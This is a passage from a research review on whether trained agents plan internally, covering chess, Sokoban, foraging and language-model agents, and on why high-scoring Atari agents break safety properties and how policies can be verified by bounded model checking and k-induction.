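Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so making a network bolder should help it solve them whatever caused its mistakes. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the best setting solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the newly solved puzzles came from the second group, where the network had no correct answer to recover. Steering therefore does more than remove an override. The change it makes is also large, at half the average length of the activations.

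Sandmann and colleagues found that the safety-related concepts worked much better than 50 random directions, which is some evidence that the effect is specific. They also considered whether steering merely makes T82 more likely to choose captures and checks. Concepts that closely track such moves tended to work better, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this tendency would predict. The exception was the safety of the player's own king, which helped only in the last layers.

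When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, the correct move's probability changed little in the middle layers on the forgotten puzzles they recovered. About three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. This supports their claim that the final layer suppresses good moves. Excessive caution is a plausible reason, but they acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism.

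The best steering setting raised the share of general puzzles T82 solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With steering, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had solved, or about 1.5% of those. Steering might do more harm in ordinary games, where a sacrifice is usually a mistake. The last layers also do not always suppress sacrifices. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the probability of a winning bishop sacrifice rises from 23% at layer 11 to 93% in the final output.

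### Other Leela networks

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran their lookahead and steering experiments only on T82. They could not check whether rescaling activations after each addition contributes to the forgetting, because all of Leela's transformers do this.

The newer BT4 network may be a parallel case. Lin and colleagues attribute its missed checkmate in one to excessive concern with defence. Switching off the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 had almost the same effect as removing the pawn from the board. But this is a single position, and BT4 had preferred a pawn capture that gives check, which is not a quiet move.

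## Does the evidence for planning extend to other agents, including language models?

Outside Sokoban and chess, there is much less evidence that trained networks plan internally. In two other games, researchers have read information about future movements from agents' networks, but they have not shown that the agents act on it. Most of the evidence about agents built on language models concerns their behaviour and the text they write.

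### From Sokoban to Mini PacMan

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory is laid out like the board and it runs several times before each move. So Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on two less specialised Sokoban networks. One had nine layers that ran only once per move. It solved 94.2% of unfamiliar levels, and with five thinking steps it solved another 5.3% of medium levels. Probes could decode its plans for the boxes from layers 6 to 8, and editing those plans worked best at layer 6. The other network was a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Edits after its first block redirected both the agent and the boxes very reliably.

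Planning in Sokoban therefore doesn't seem to require repeated runs or memory. But both networks keep a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so they can easily store a plan made of arrows on squares.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on a different game, Mini PacMan. The agent moves through a 13 × 13 maze, eating food while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns. The researchers first looked for the arrows they had found in Sokoban, which show how the agent will next enter each square, however much later that happens, but found little sign of them. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. Predicting the direction of movement as well required a probe that also took input from the neighbouring squares.

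The decoded squares usually formed connected paths, often leading to a pill or an edible ghost. A short plan makes sense in this game because the ghosts keep moving, so a route for the whole level would soon be out of date. But the researchers chose the 16-step limit after their first attempt had failed, and they did not test whether editing the network's activations would change the agent's path. They call these results preliminary and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

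### Foraging in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an environment that is much less like a board game. In ForageWorld, the agent lives on a 96 × 96 grid but sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Eating the cows in one place uses them up for a while, so the agent has to leave and return later. The map changes in every episode. At each step the reward is

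r = 0.1 × (1 + a − b)

where a is the number of the agent's four levels (health, food, drink and energy) that are above half, and b is the number below half.

The agents were model-free. The researchers trained them with PPO for three billion steps, using a recurrent network that carries 512 numbers from one step to the next as its memory. In the main version, they also trained the network to estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point.

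Trained agents explored a new map in widening loops and later returned to feeding places by direct routes. Agents without memory often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents about where to return. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen many cows. They also avoided places where they had met predators, but this effect was much smaller.

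This analysis is only weak evidence of planning. The researchers assumed that the agent chose each feeding place 50 steps before eating there, so meals it found by chance also count as choices. The statistical model accounts for only a small part of the variation in the choices (pseudo-R² = 0.12). An agent could also show these preferences by following a rule such as "go back to the last place with many cows", without predicting what will happen there.

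Simmons-Edler and colleagues then fitted linear formulas that used the 512 numbers inside the network to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future. For up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, these predictions were better than a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. The researchers interpret this as a capacity for long-range memory and planning.

The result for future positions may have a simpler explanation. An agent's current position is a good guide to where it will be 50 steps later, especially if, like these agents, it sleeps about a quarter of the time and often returns to its starting point. A network that represents only the agent's current position might therefore pass the test. A stricter baseline would predict the agent's future position from its actual position and recent movements.

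The extra training task complicates the claim further, because when the researchers removed it, the predictions fell to chance for both past and future positions. Agents trained without it did worse in large arenas, but their patterns of movement changed little. They could therefore forage in a planning-like way without any representation of position that this method could detect. Removing a training task also produces a different network, so it cannot replace editing the activations of a trained one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did no such editing, and their results do not show that the agents act on a plan.

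### Written plans and internal plans

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by generating text, so it can write out a plan before it acts. The plan then becomes part of its input. The agent can describe two routes, compare their consequences and choose one, even if its network never compares two routes while producing any one word. This can count as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition if the comparison affects what the agent does.

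Written planning and internal planning need separate evidence, because a network might plan several steps ahead before it writes anything, and an agent might write a sensible plan and then do something else. Researchers can test whether an agent depends on its written plan by changing the text, but they have to examine the network's activations to find an internal plan.

### Early mistakes in step-by-step reasoning

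Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that step-by-step reasoning makes language-model agents short-sighted. They tested agents on questions that can be answered by following links in a large database of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent has to go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. A link from the film to its shooting location might look more relevant to a question about a place, but it leads away from the answer.

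The researchers call such a first step a myopic trap. It gets one of the best immediate scores, but it makes the answer unreachable or much further away than another available step would. Each agent received a part of the database that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain its failures. The researchers compared four ways of choosing a step:

- **Single step** takes the link with the best immediate score.
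- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial routes with the best total of immediate scores.
- **Lookahead** follows each link a little further, to a depth of two, and picks the one with the best total.
- **FLARE**, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has the language model judge whole routes. It takes one step and then plans again.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions.

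| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the agent first went wrong | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after going wrong | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Considering more routes did not prevent early mistakes when the agent still ranked the routes by immediate scores. Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step method did. The differences in performance disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start with a correct step, and every method failed when they forced a trap.

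As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly under the single-step method and beam search, and more slowly under lookahead. A comparison between whole sets of questions doesn't show the same advantage. Questions in CWQ typically need two to four links, and those in WebQSP mostly need one or two. Averaged over four language models and two agent designs, the single-step method answered 59.8% of CWQ and 78.2% of WebQSP questions correctly, while FLARE answered 71.8% and 89.9%. Both methods did about 18 percentage points worse on CWQ, so FLARE's benefit was not clearly larger where questions needed more links, though the sets differ in other ways too.

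Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can lose an arbitrarily large reward. Limited lookahead can fail too. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, its loss in the worst case is at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 13 and k = 2, the agent can miss four of the largest rewards. The proof puts each reward just beyond the point where the agent stops looking.

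The argument against step-by-step choice assumes that each step's score ignores later rewards, so it does not apply to agents such as the Q-learner, whose scores include them. The proof also does not cover a model that writes out several complete routes and compares them before it acts. In the experiments, "reasoning" means choosing the next step that looks best, and the models tested are Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024.

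One of Wang and colleagues' own results also suggests that training can make up for the lack of explicit search. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without it.

### From one period to the whole task

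In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), Shen, Fan and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning on 2,200 generated tasks in which early decisions limit later ones. The tasks involved managing stock, planning deliveries and negotiating. A program solved the mathematical problem behind each task before a language model turned the problem into an environment, so the researchers could score every result exactly. A simple default strategy scored 0, and the best possible result with full information scored 1.

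To find out where the original model went wrong, they presented five types of optimisation problem in three forms.

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything written out, one answer required | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Decisions made in sequence, all figures given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Decisions made in sequence, figures to be looked up | 0.204 | 0.815 |

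The original model could already work out solutions to these problems, but it did badly when it had to carry out a solution through a series of decisions. Missing information explains little of this, because giving the model all the figures at the start hardly helped.

In one example, the model had to choose items over seven periods, with a single budget of 29 units for all of them. Before training, it looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three periods and scored 0. After training, it wrote that it needed to plan across all seven periods, made one allocation for the whole task and scored 1.

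Shen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often the model changed its approach this way. But larger tests of the same type of problem fit the explanation. With 11 items and 11 periods, the original model scored 0.085, while a copy trained at that size scored 0.946. With 6 items and 5 periods, the improvement was only 0.412, partly because the original model did better there.

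Both versions could write and run Python programs, so a program may have worked out the best allocation, rather than the network itself. Using this tool more often explains only 0.030 of an average improvement of 0.443 across eight types of problem. But a model can also learn to give its program the whole problem instead of one period at a time. That would improve the agent's planning even if the network itself searched no further ahead.

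The training also helped with unfamiliar tasks. In a simulation of running online shops for 365 days, the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844 over five runs. Scores also rose on all eight types of generated problem that the model had not trained on. On one type, choosing items under a shared budget, the score rose from 0.117 to 0.843, but on another, where the agent pays to inspect options before claiming one, it rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. The trained model's word choices differed only modestly from the original's, and the researchers suggest that training may have brought out abilities it already had.

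### A proof that transformers can learn to search

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small transformer can learn a search procedure from rewards alone. The agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every branching point has k branches. At each step it can go down a branch or back up. It sees where it is and whether it has reached a dead end or the goal, and it receives a reward only at the goal. Repeating an action at the same position in the tree ends the attempt.

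The network learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and backs up when it fails. It uses two attention heads:

- One head retrieves the branches that the agent has already tried at its current position and makes the network less likely to choose them again.
- The other detects dead ends and makes the network more likely to go back up.

When the agent has tried every branch at a point, the first head suppresses all of them, which leaves going up as the best option.

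The researchers train the network on trees with one level of branches, then on trees with two. After the first stage, its chance of success on a tree with l levels is at most of the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, because it has not learned to back out of a branch after exhausting its options. After the second stage, it succeeds almost every time on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. If the goal is more likely to lie down some branches than others, the best policy under slight discounting tries the more likely branches first. The network showed this behaviour in experiments, but the proof about the training process covers only the case where all branches are equally likely to lead to the goal.

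The proof needs strong assumptions. The network starts with all trainable weights at zero, and the researchers fix most of the possible attention connections at zero throughout training. The numerical codes for different positions are perpendicular, so the network cannot confuse them. Training follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from a sample of attempts, and in the two-level stage it changes only one set of weights. Simulations with three branches, sampled attempts and trees of up to four levels broadly agreed with the theory, but a pretrained language model is far more complicated than this network.

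Even when all the assumptions hold, Yang and colleagues' agent does not look ahead. It finds out where a branch leads by following it, which is safe because it can always go back. In Sokoban, the same method would fail as soon as the agent pushed a box into a corner. A language model could avoid that problem by writing out its search, since it can abandon a bad route on the page without affecting the real task. But it would have to predict the result of each move, which Yang and colleagues' agent never has to do.

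### Do longer tasks use deeper layers?

*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examined the layers of several language models during research, programming and data-table tasks. Each task took several turns, and in each turn the agent reasoned, used a tool and received a result. Cui and Luo skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the output of later layers. In the first turn, most effects were small and limited to nearby layers. By the fourth, skipping a layer affected many more of the later layers, including distant ones.

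Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more of their depth as tasks become more complex. But the text a model has to process also grows with every turn, and they did not test long texts that required no planning. Their measure may itself favour long texts, because it takes the largest effect at any position in the text, and a longer text has more positions where a large effect could occur.

Cui and Luo found that the layers in two versions of Qwen3 stopped making major changes to the direction of the internal representation about 40% of the way through the network, but the predicted next word became stable only after 92% to 98% of the layers. The later layers might be computing consequences, or they might be determining the exact wording of a command. Using more layers does not establish that a model looks further ahead, as with the chess network that used deeper layers for stronger play. Cui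 and Luo did not look for a representation of future actions.

### What a high score leaves open

The failures Wang and colleagues found do not show that current models cannot plan. The newer model Shen and colleagues trained did well on many tasks in which early decisions limit later ones. An agent that chose whatever looked best at each step, ignoring later consequences, would be unlikely to do well on these tasks.

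Such results do not show how a model succeeds. It might compare plans in writing, look ahead inside its network, use a search program, or try actions and remember which ones failed, as the tree-searching agent does. It might also recognise patterns that let it choose well without predicting much, or combine several of these methods. Performance also depends on more than the network, since the same language models did better in Wang and colleagues' tests when FLARE chose their steps. An agent that can keep notes or run programs may need to hold less of the plan in its network's activations.

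## Why do high-scoring Atari agents break simple safety properties?

We also can't tell from a high score whether an agent avoids dangers it could easily escape. In the broadest test of this, Giacobbe and Kroening checked seven trained Atari agents against their 43 safety properties. The agents broke most of them, including one they could have kept by briefly holding their fire. The researchers suggest several reasons, some of which can be tested against later experiments.

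### Checking every game from 30 starts

To get the best agents available, Giacobbe and Kroening ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each placed among the top five. They kept the leading ones for which they could find trained agents with benchmark scores. These were A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. They added the older DQN for comparison. All five algorithms are model-free. Some of the seven agents share an algorithm and differ only in the software that implements it.

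The console's memory contains the information needed to label states as safe or unsafe, but it is hard to interpret, so the researchers used other signals. For properties about dying, a program checks whether the life counter has just dropped. In *Boxing*, it adds up the points the agent has lost, because 100 hits by the opponent amount to a knockout. In *Assault*, the agent loses a life both when its gun overheats and when an enemy laser hits it, so the program identifies overheating by checking for pixels of particular colours in particular places. The researchers found that pixel-based labels took the most work to write and were the most prone to mistakes.

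Apart from how they start, Atari games are deterministic, and these agents always choose the same action in the same situation. The starting state therefore fixes the rest of the game. The researchers created 30 starting states for each agent by varying how long it waited before its first move. They followed each game until it ended or five minutes had passed. These 30 games cover everything that can happen from those starting states within that time. An agent satisfied a property only if none of its 30 games contained an unsafe state.

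### Most properties failed

Testing seven agents on 43 properties gave 301 analyses, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24%). Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent. Only four were satisfied by all seven, and three of those were minimal properties, which an agent has to meet to score much at all. These four properties account for 28 of the 72 successes. The other 44 are spread over the remaining 15 properties, on which the agents differed. IQN had the most safe traces, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached 50%.

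The figure of 24 makes the agents look worse than they are, because many of the properties are very demanding. The researchers' code repository, *bounded-prescience*, lists losing a single life as a violation in 18 games. Other properties require the agent to knock down every pin in *Bowling* and to knock out its opponent in *Boxing*. A good human player would often violate these properties too, and the last two are closer to performance targets than to safety requirements.

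Giacobbe and Kroening write in the published summary of their work that the shallow properties require no planning or foresight. The repository's examples include never overheating the gun in *Assault*, never running out of fuel in *Gravitar*, and, in the basketball game *Double Dunk*, never stepping out of bounds and never losing the ball by shooting before clearing it. Yet three of the shallow properties were each violated by at least one agent, and all seven agents violated the one about overheating. Some agents did satisfy properties that look hard to a human player, such as never dying.

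Giacobbe and Kroening conclude that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, and that relatively rare violations remain. This fits poorly with their own counts. Agents passed fewer than a quarter of the analyses, and in most analyses either all 30 traces were safe or none were. DQN broke at least 26 of the 43 properties in all of its traces, and IQN broke at least 21. The conclusion is easier to defend if "most of the time" refers to moments within a game. An agent that overheats its gun once in five minutes violates the property, but it is safe for nearly all of that time.

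Agents with higher rewards tended to have more safe traces, with a correlation of 0.69. A straight line relating the two would account for about 48% of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Part of this relationship comes from the choice of properties, because many labels are based on lives and points, which also affect the score. The correlation makes reward a reasonable guide to which of two agents is safer overall, but not to whether a particular agent will overheat its gun.

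### What a pass or a failure means

If the label is right, a violation in this audit is certain, because the agent reached the unsafe state. A pass is much weaker evidence because the 30 games differ only in how long the agent waits at the beginning, and a different start might lead to a violation that did not occur in any of them.

The audit also left out sticky actions, a common test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Random repeats would have made the number of possible traces enormous. They could also make a shallow property harder to keep. With a 25% chance of a repeat, an agent that stops firing at the last possible moment will fire again and overheat a quarter of the time, so it has to stop earlier to be reasonably safe.

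The choice of properties is another difficulty. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same collection of labels and describes the one for *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. Surfacing with a diver on board earns points and refills the oxygen tank, but it counts as unsafe if the submarine still has plenty of oxygen and fewer than six divers, because surfacing early makes the game unnecessarily hard. An agent that breaks this rule may be playing badly, but few people would call it dangerous.

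The audit's size also differs slightly between versions. The published summary gives 42 properties and six agents, and defines a minimal property as one that random agents satisfy more than half the time. The main result is the same, with 24 properties that every agent violated and four that every agent satisfied.

### Why the gun overheats

In *Assault*, a mothership keeps sending out smaller ships, and the player earns points by shooting them. To avoid overheating, an agent only needs to stop firing when the heat bar is nearly full, so it is surprising that none of the seven agents reliably did.

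In model-free training, how easily an agent learns a property depends mainly on how the property affects reward. The puzzle comes partly from assuming that properties are easier to learn if they need less foresight. A good throw in *Bowling* earns points hundreds of frames later, and training gradually raises the value of the choices that led to them, as it did for the large coin in the five-square game. Similarly, whether an agent learns to protect its gun depends on how much overheating reduces its reward, and it matters little how late the agent can still avoid overheating.

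Overheating may reduce the agent's discounted reward very little. The agent loses a life, not points, so the main penalty is that the game ends sooner. Atari agents typically make about 15 decisions a second, and a common discount factor is 0.99. Suppose that losing a life now means scoring 1,000 fewer points a minute later, after 900 more decisions. The discounted loss is 1,000 × 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.12 points. If one more shot is likely to earn even a single point, an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values will fire. Better foresight would not change its decision, because its Q-values already include the later loss, discounted as it was in training.

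This calculation leaves out some losses. The agent may miss chances to score just after it loses a life, and when it loses its last life, it stops scoring immediately. Some training programs also treat each lost life as the end of the game, which makes the loss immediate every time. The calculation therefore shows how an agent could have good reason to overheat its gun, but it doesn't establish that these seven agents had such a reason.

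Safety may have brought the agents little reward. When Giacobbe and Kroening added a shield that blocked unsafe actions, the agents' average reward rose only marginally, and they suggest that this is why training had not removed the violations. The agents may also have had trouble reading the heat bar, since Atari agents usually see a shrunken, grey version of the screen. The researchers did not examine the networks, so nobody knows whether the agents represented the heat and ignored it or never represented it.

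### How a good average can hide a disaster

Giacobbe and Kroening also point out that training maximises average reward, whereas safety depends on the worst case. A simple example shows how the two come apart. A cautious policy scores 100 in every game. A risky policy scores 110 in most games but loses 50 of those points in 5% of them, when it has an accident. Its average is

110 − 0.05 × 50 = 107.5

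Training for average reward therefore favours the risky policy, even though it has an accident in one game out of 20. An agent that predicted all of this correctly would still choose the risky policy, so more foresight would not help. The cautious policy would be better on average only if an accident lost the agent more than 200 points.

This argument is sound but explains only a small part of the audit's results. An agent with a 5% accident rate should break the property in one or two games out of 30, and has a 21% chance of finishing all 30 safely if the games are independent. The audit found few cases like that. When an agent breaks a property in every game, its average reward already includes any reward lost to the violation each time, so the average does not hide a rare disaster. Either the violation reduces the reward too little to matter, or the agent has not learned to avoid it.

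Rare failures of this kind do occur in other tasks. *VESPA* (2026) describes six policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart. All six had nearly the maximum average return, but a verification program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. Because the program sometimes reports dangers that aren't real, the researchers also looked for actual failures, and in some cases found episodes that broke the safety constraint before step 200. Most starting states led to good episodes, so the few failures barely lowered the average. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), well-trained navigation agents reached their goals at a satisfactory rate, but every agent tested sometimes collided with obstacles.

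One remedy is to judge a policy by its worst games, but this helps only if training can find a policy that satisfies the new objective. In the example above, the worst 10% of the risky policy's games average 85 points (half of them score 60 and half 110), so this measure favors the cautious policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) similarly averages the safety costs of the worst tenth of episodes. In navigation tasks with many hazards, tightening the safety constraints made the agents' return collapse before the worst episodes came within the permitted limit. In locomotion tasks, the worst episodes could be brought under control, because the agents often produced episodes that were both safe and high-scoring.

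### Do later agents do better?

The algorithms in the audit date from 2015 to 2018. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used the same labels to test a newer agent, DreamerV3, on five games with sticky actions. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. Each step lasts four frames, so a sequence covers 60 frames, six times the limit for a shallow property. This is background planning, which means the agent does not search when it acts.

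They also trained a version of DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations, which directly tests whether agents break safety properties because the reward omits them. The table shows the total violations during 10 million training decisions. Rainbow has no result for *Double Dunk* because it failed to learn the game.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
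| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

*Double Dunk* is the most relevant result because both of its labels concern shallow properties. DreamerV3 had almost nine violations per 100 decisions, more than four times IQN's rate, although both agents had a best score of 24. Learning from imagined futures evidently did not teach DreamerV3 to stay within the court. A version of DreamerV3 with a shield also reached 24, with only 66,248 violations, so an agent can get that score without breaking the rules as often as the unshielded DreamerV3 did.

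With the penalty, violations fell by more than half in *Double Dunk* and slightly in *Assault* and *Seaquest*, but rose in the other two games. Many of the violations in *Double Dunk* may therefore occur because the reward omits the safety property, but adding the property to the objective does not reliably reduce violations. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the penalty method is sensitive to its settings.

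These figures include violations from early training, when any agent plays badly, and each comes from a single run, so they do not replicate the 2021 audit. The label for *Assault* also combines overheating with being hit by a laser, so these totals don't show how often the newer agent overheated its gun.

### Would more training solve the problem?

Giacobbe and Kroening mention insufficient training as another possible cause. In individual traces, they often saw an agent handle a complex and dangerous situation correctly and then fail in a simple one. This suggests that some agents had the necessary skill but did not apply it reliably. Agents trained with different implementations of the same algorithm also differed noticeably in safety, which is hard to explain by the reward alone.

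The later *Assault* results partly support this explanation. When Goodall and Belardinelli used a shield throughout training, DreamerV3's best score rose from 14,738 to 44,467 and its violations fell by a third. If safer play can earn that much more, the unshielded agent had failed to find the better policy rather than traded safety for points. But the unshielded agent trained for only a fifth of the usual time, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

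Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a simpler test in small grid worlds based on MiniGrid. In one, an agent must cross slippery tiles near lava to reach a goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava, so the reward does include the danger. Averaged over five runs, unshielded agents trained with PPO reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield earned a high reward early on and had few accidents, so a safer way of crossing existed.

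Such an agent may gain little by taking the safer route. If a short route carries a 5% risk of lava, its expected reward before discounting is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 1 for a safe route. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 10 extra steps also multiplies the reward by about 0.90. The two routes are then almost equally good, and a longer detour would make the dangerous one better. PPO also takes random actions during training, and on a slippery tile next to lava, one of these can cause an accident. Some of the violations may therefore come from exploration and would disappear if the trained agent always took its most probable action.

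In a second grid world, the agent had to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The unshielded agents failed at both the task and the safety requirement, earning little reward and repeatedly getting caught. This looks like a failure to learn rather than a case where a high average reward obscures accidents.

Even when training reduces accidents, it may become less effective as they become rarer. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that rare violations provide only sparse feedback about safety. If an agent has an accident once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains no accidents about 90% of the time. Most updates to its policy then reflect only differences in reward, and some may make the agent slightly less careful.

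## How can a trained policy be tested by looking ahead?

The Atari audit covered only 30 starting states for each agent. Other methods can cover infinitely many starting states at once, or put an agent into the situations where it is most likely to fail. In most of these methods, the tester looks ahead, whether or not the agent does.

### Three policies for a cart

In this example, a cart starts at rest 10 metres from a wall. At each step, a policy either accelerates, which raises the speed by 1 up to a maximum of 3, or brakes, which lowers it by 1 down to a minimum of 0. The cart then rolls forward a number of metres equal to its new speed. It hits the wall if the distance falls to 0 or below.

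All three policies accelerate until the cart is close to the wall and then brake. They differ only in whether they start braking 3, 5 or 6 metres from the wall.

| Step | 3-metre policy | 5-metre and 6-metre policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m, speed 0 | 10 m, speed 0 |
| 1 | 9 m, speed 1 | 9 m, speed 1 |
| 2 | 7 m, speed 2 | 7 m, speed 2 |
| 3 | 4 m, speed 3 | 4 m, speed 3 |
| 4 | 1 m, speed 3 | 2 m, speed 2 |
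| 5 | hits the wall | 1 m, speed 1 |
| 6 | – | 1 m, speed 0 |

The 5-metre and 6-metre policies behave identically here because the cart jumps from 7 metres to 4. Each policy reacts only to the current distance and does not look ahead.

### Bounded model checking

In bounded model checking, the tester chooses a number of steps k and gives a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints) a description of every possible run of that length. The solver then looks for a run that reaches an unsafe state, which means states x₀ to xₖ that satisfy

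I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". I(x) is true if a run may start in x, T(x, x′) is true if the policy's action in x can lead to x′, and B(x) is true if x is unsafe. Writing T requires equations or rules for both the policy and the environment.

For the 3-metre policy, the formula has no solution at k = 4. At k = 5, the solver returns the crash in the table. If the tester had stopped at k = 4, the proof would have been correct, but it would have covered only the four steps before the crash.

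Unlike a simulation, one query can cover a whole range of starts. If the cart may start at rest anywhere from 9 to 10 metres away, there are infinitely many possible runs, and the solver considers all of them. At k = 5 it would find that the 5-metre policy crashes from 9 metres. The cart passes through 8 metres and 6 metres while still accelerating, reaches 3 metres at speed 3, and can no longer stop in time.

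### Extending the proof to all time

A technique called k-induction can turn a check of a few steps into a proof about runs of any length. It drops the condition on where the run starts and looks for k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one:

T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ B(xₖ)

The symbol ¬ means "not". Suppose the formula has no solution, and bounded model checking has shown that the first k states of every real run are safe. Then the policy is safe forever, because the first unsafe state of any run would have to come after k safe ones.

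This works for the 6-metre policy with k = 3. The longest run into the wall contains only two safe states, 3 metres at speed 3 and then 1 metre at speed 2. The policy never brings the cart to 3 metres at speed 3, because the cart would have to come from 6 metres, where the policy already brakes. A purely reactive rule can therefore be proved safe for all time.

For the 5-metre policy, k-induction fails at every k, although this policy is also safe from the normal start. A cart travelling at speed 3 from 12 metres away passes through 9 and 6 metres without braking, reaches 3 metres and crashes. It could also have started from 15 or 18 metres away, so there is always a longer run of safe states that ends in a crash. The real cart starts at rest 10 metres away and never enters such a run, but the formula does not include this starting condition.

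The tester can restore some of this information by adding an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as that the distance never exceeds 10 metres. With that constraint, k = 6 is enough to prove the 5-metre policy safe. For the 6-metre policy, a better invariant is that the distance exceeds the cart's stopping distance. Every step preserves it, so checking a single step proves safety for all time.

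Finding a useful invariant is the hard part. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) notes that no algorithm can find one in every case. With the paper's tool, a user must choose the relevant variables, and the tool then searches for suitable limits on them.

### Neural networks and over-approximation

If the cart's policy is a neural network, the solver must also handle the network's calculations. Many verifiers handle networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so an exact solver may have to check two cases for each ReLU. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Bounded model checking over k decisions needs k copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2ᵏⁿ.

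Over-approximation avoids much of this work by calculating a range that certainly contains the network's output, but may be too wide. Suppose the cart brakes if

y = ReLU(d − 2) − ReLU(d − 3)

is positive, and a noisy sensor reports a distance d between 3 and 5 metres. The true value of y is always 1. But a verifier that treats the two terms separately finds that the first lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y could be anything from −1 to 3. It cannot confirm that the cart brakes.

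The usual remedy is to split the input range into smaller pieces. If the verifier checks four pieces of half a metre each, y is at least 0.5 in all of them, which proves that the cart brakes. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

When testers cannot describe exactly how the environment will respond, they also over-approximate it by defining T to allow every real transition and perhaps some impossible ones. If the solver finds no violation, none can occur within the k steps. If it finds one, someone has to check it, because the run may be impossible in reality.

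### Checking a network that controls Internet traffic

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues combined bounded model checking with a neural-network verifier in a tool called whiRL. One policy they checked was Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. It has 48 neurons and receives 30 numbers describing the results of its last ten decisions. The verifier couldn't handle Aurora's original activation functions, so their results apply to a version they retrained with ReLUs instead.

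If at least half the data keeps getting lost, Aurora should eventually send more slowly. Eliyahu and colleagues looked for a loop of k steps in which it never slows down, and found none for any k up to 8. Each query took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. At k = 9, the solver had no answer after 24 hours.

Amir and colleagues added k-induction to the tool and proved the same property for runs of any length, using k = 5 and about 4.5 hours of computation. They showed that under these conditions Aurora cannot make five decisions in a row without lowering its rate. It doesn't always lower the rate immediately, and the 2021 whiRL study had found a case where it kept sending at the same rate despite heavy losses.

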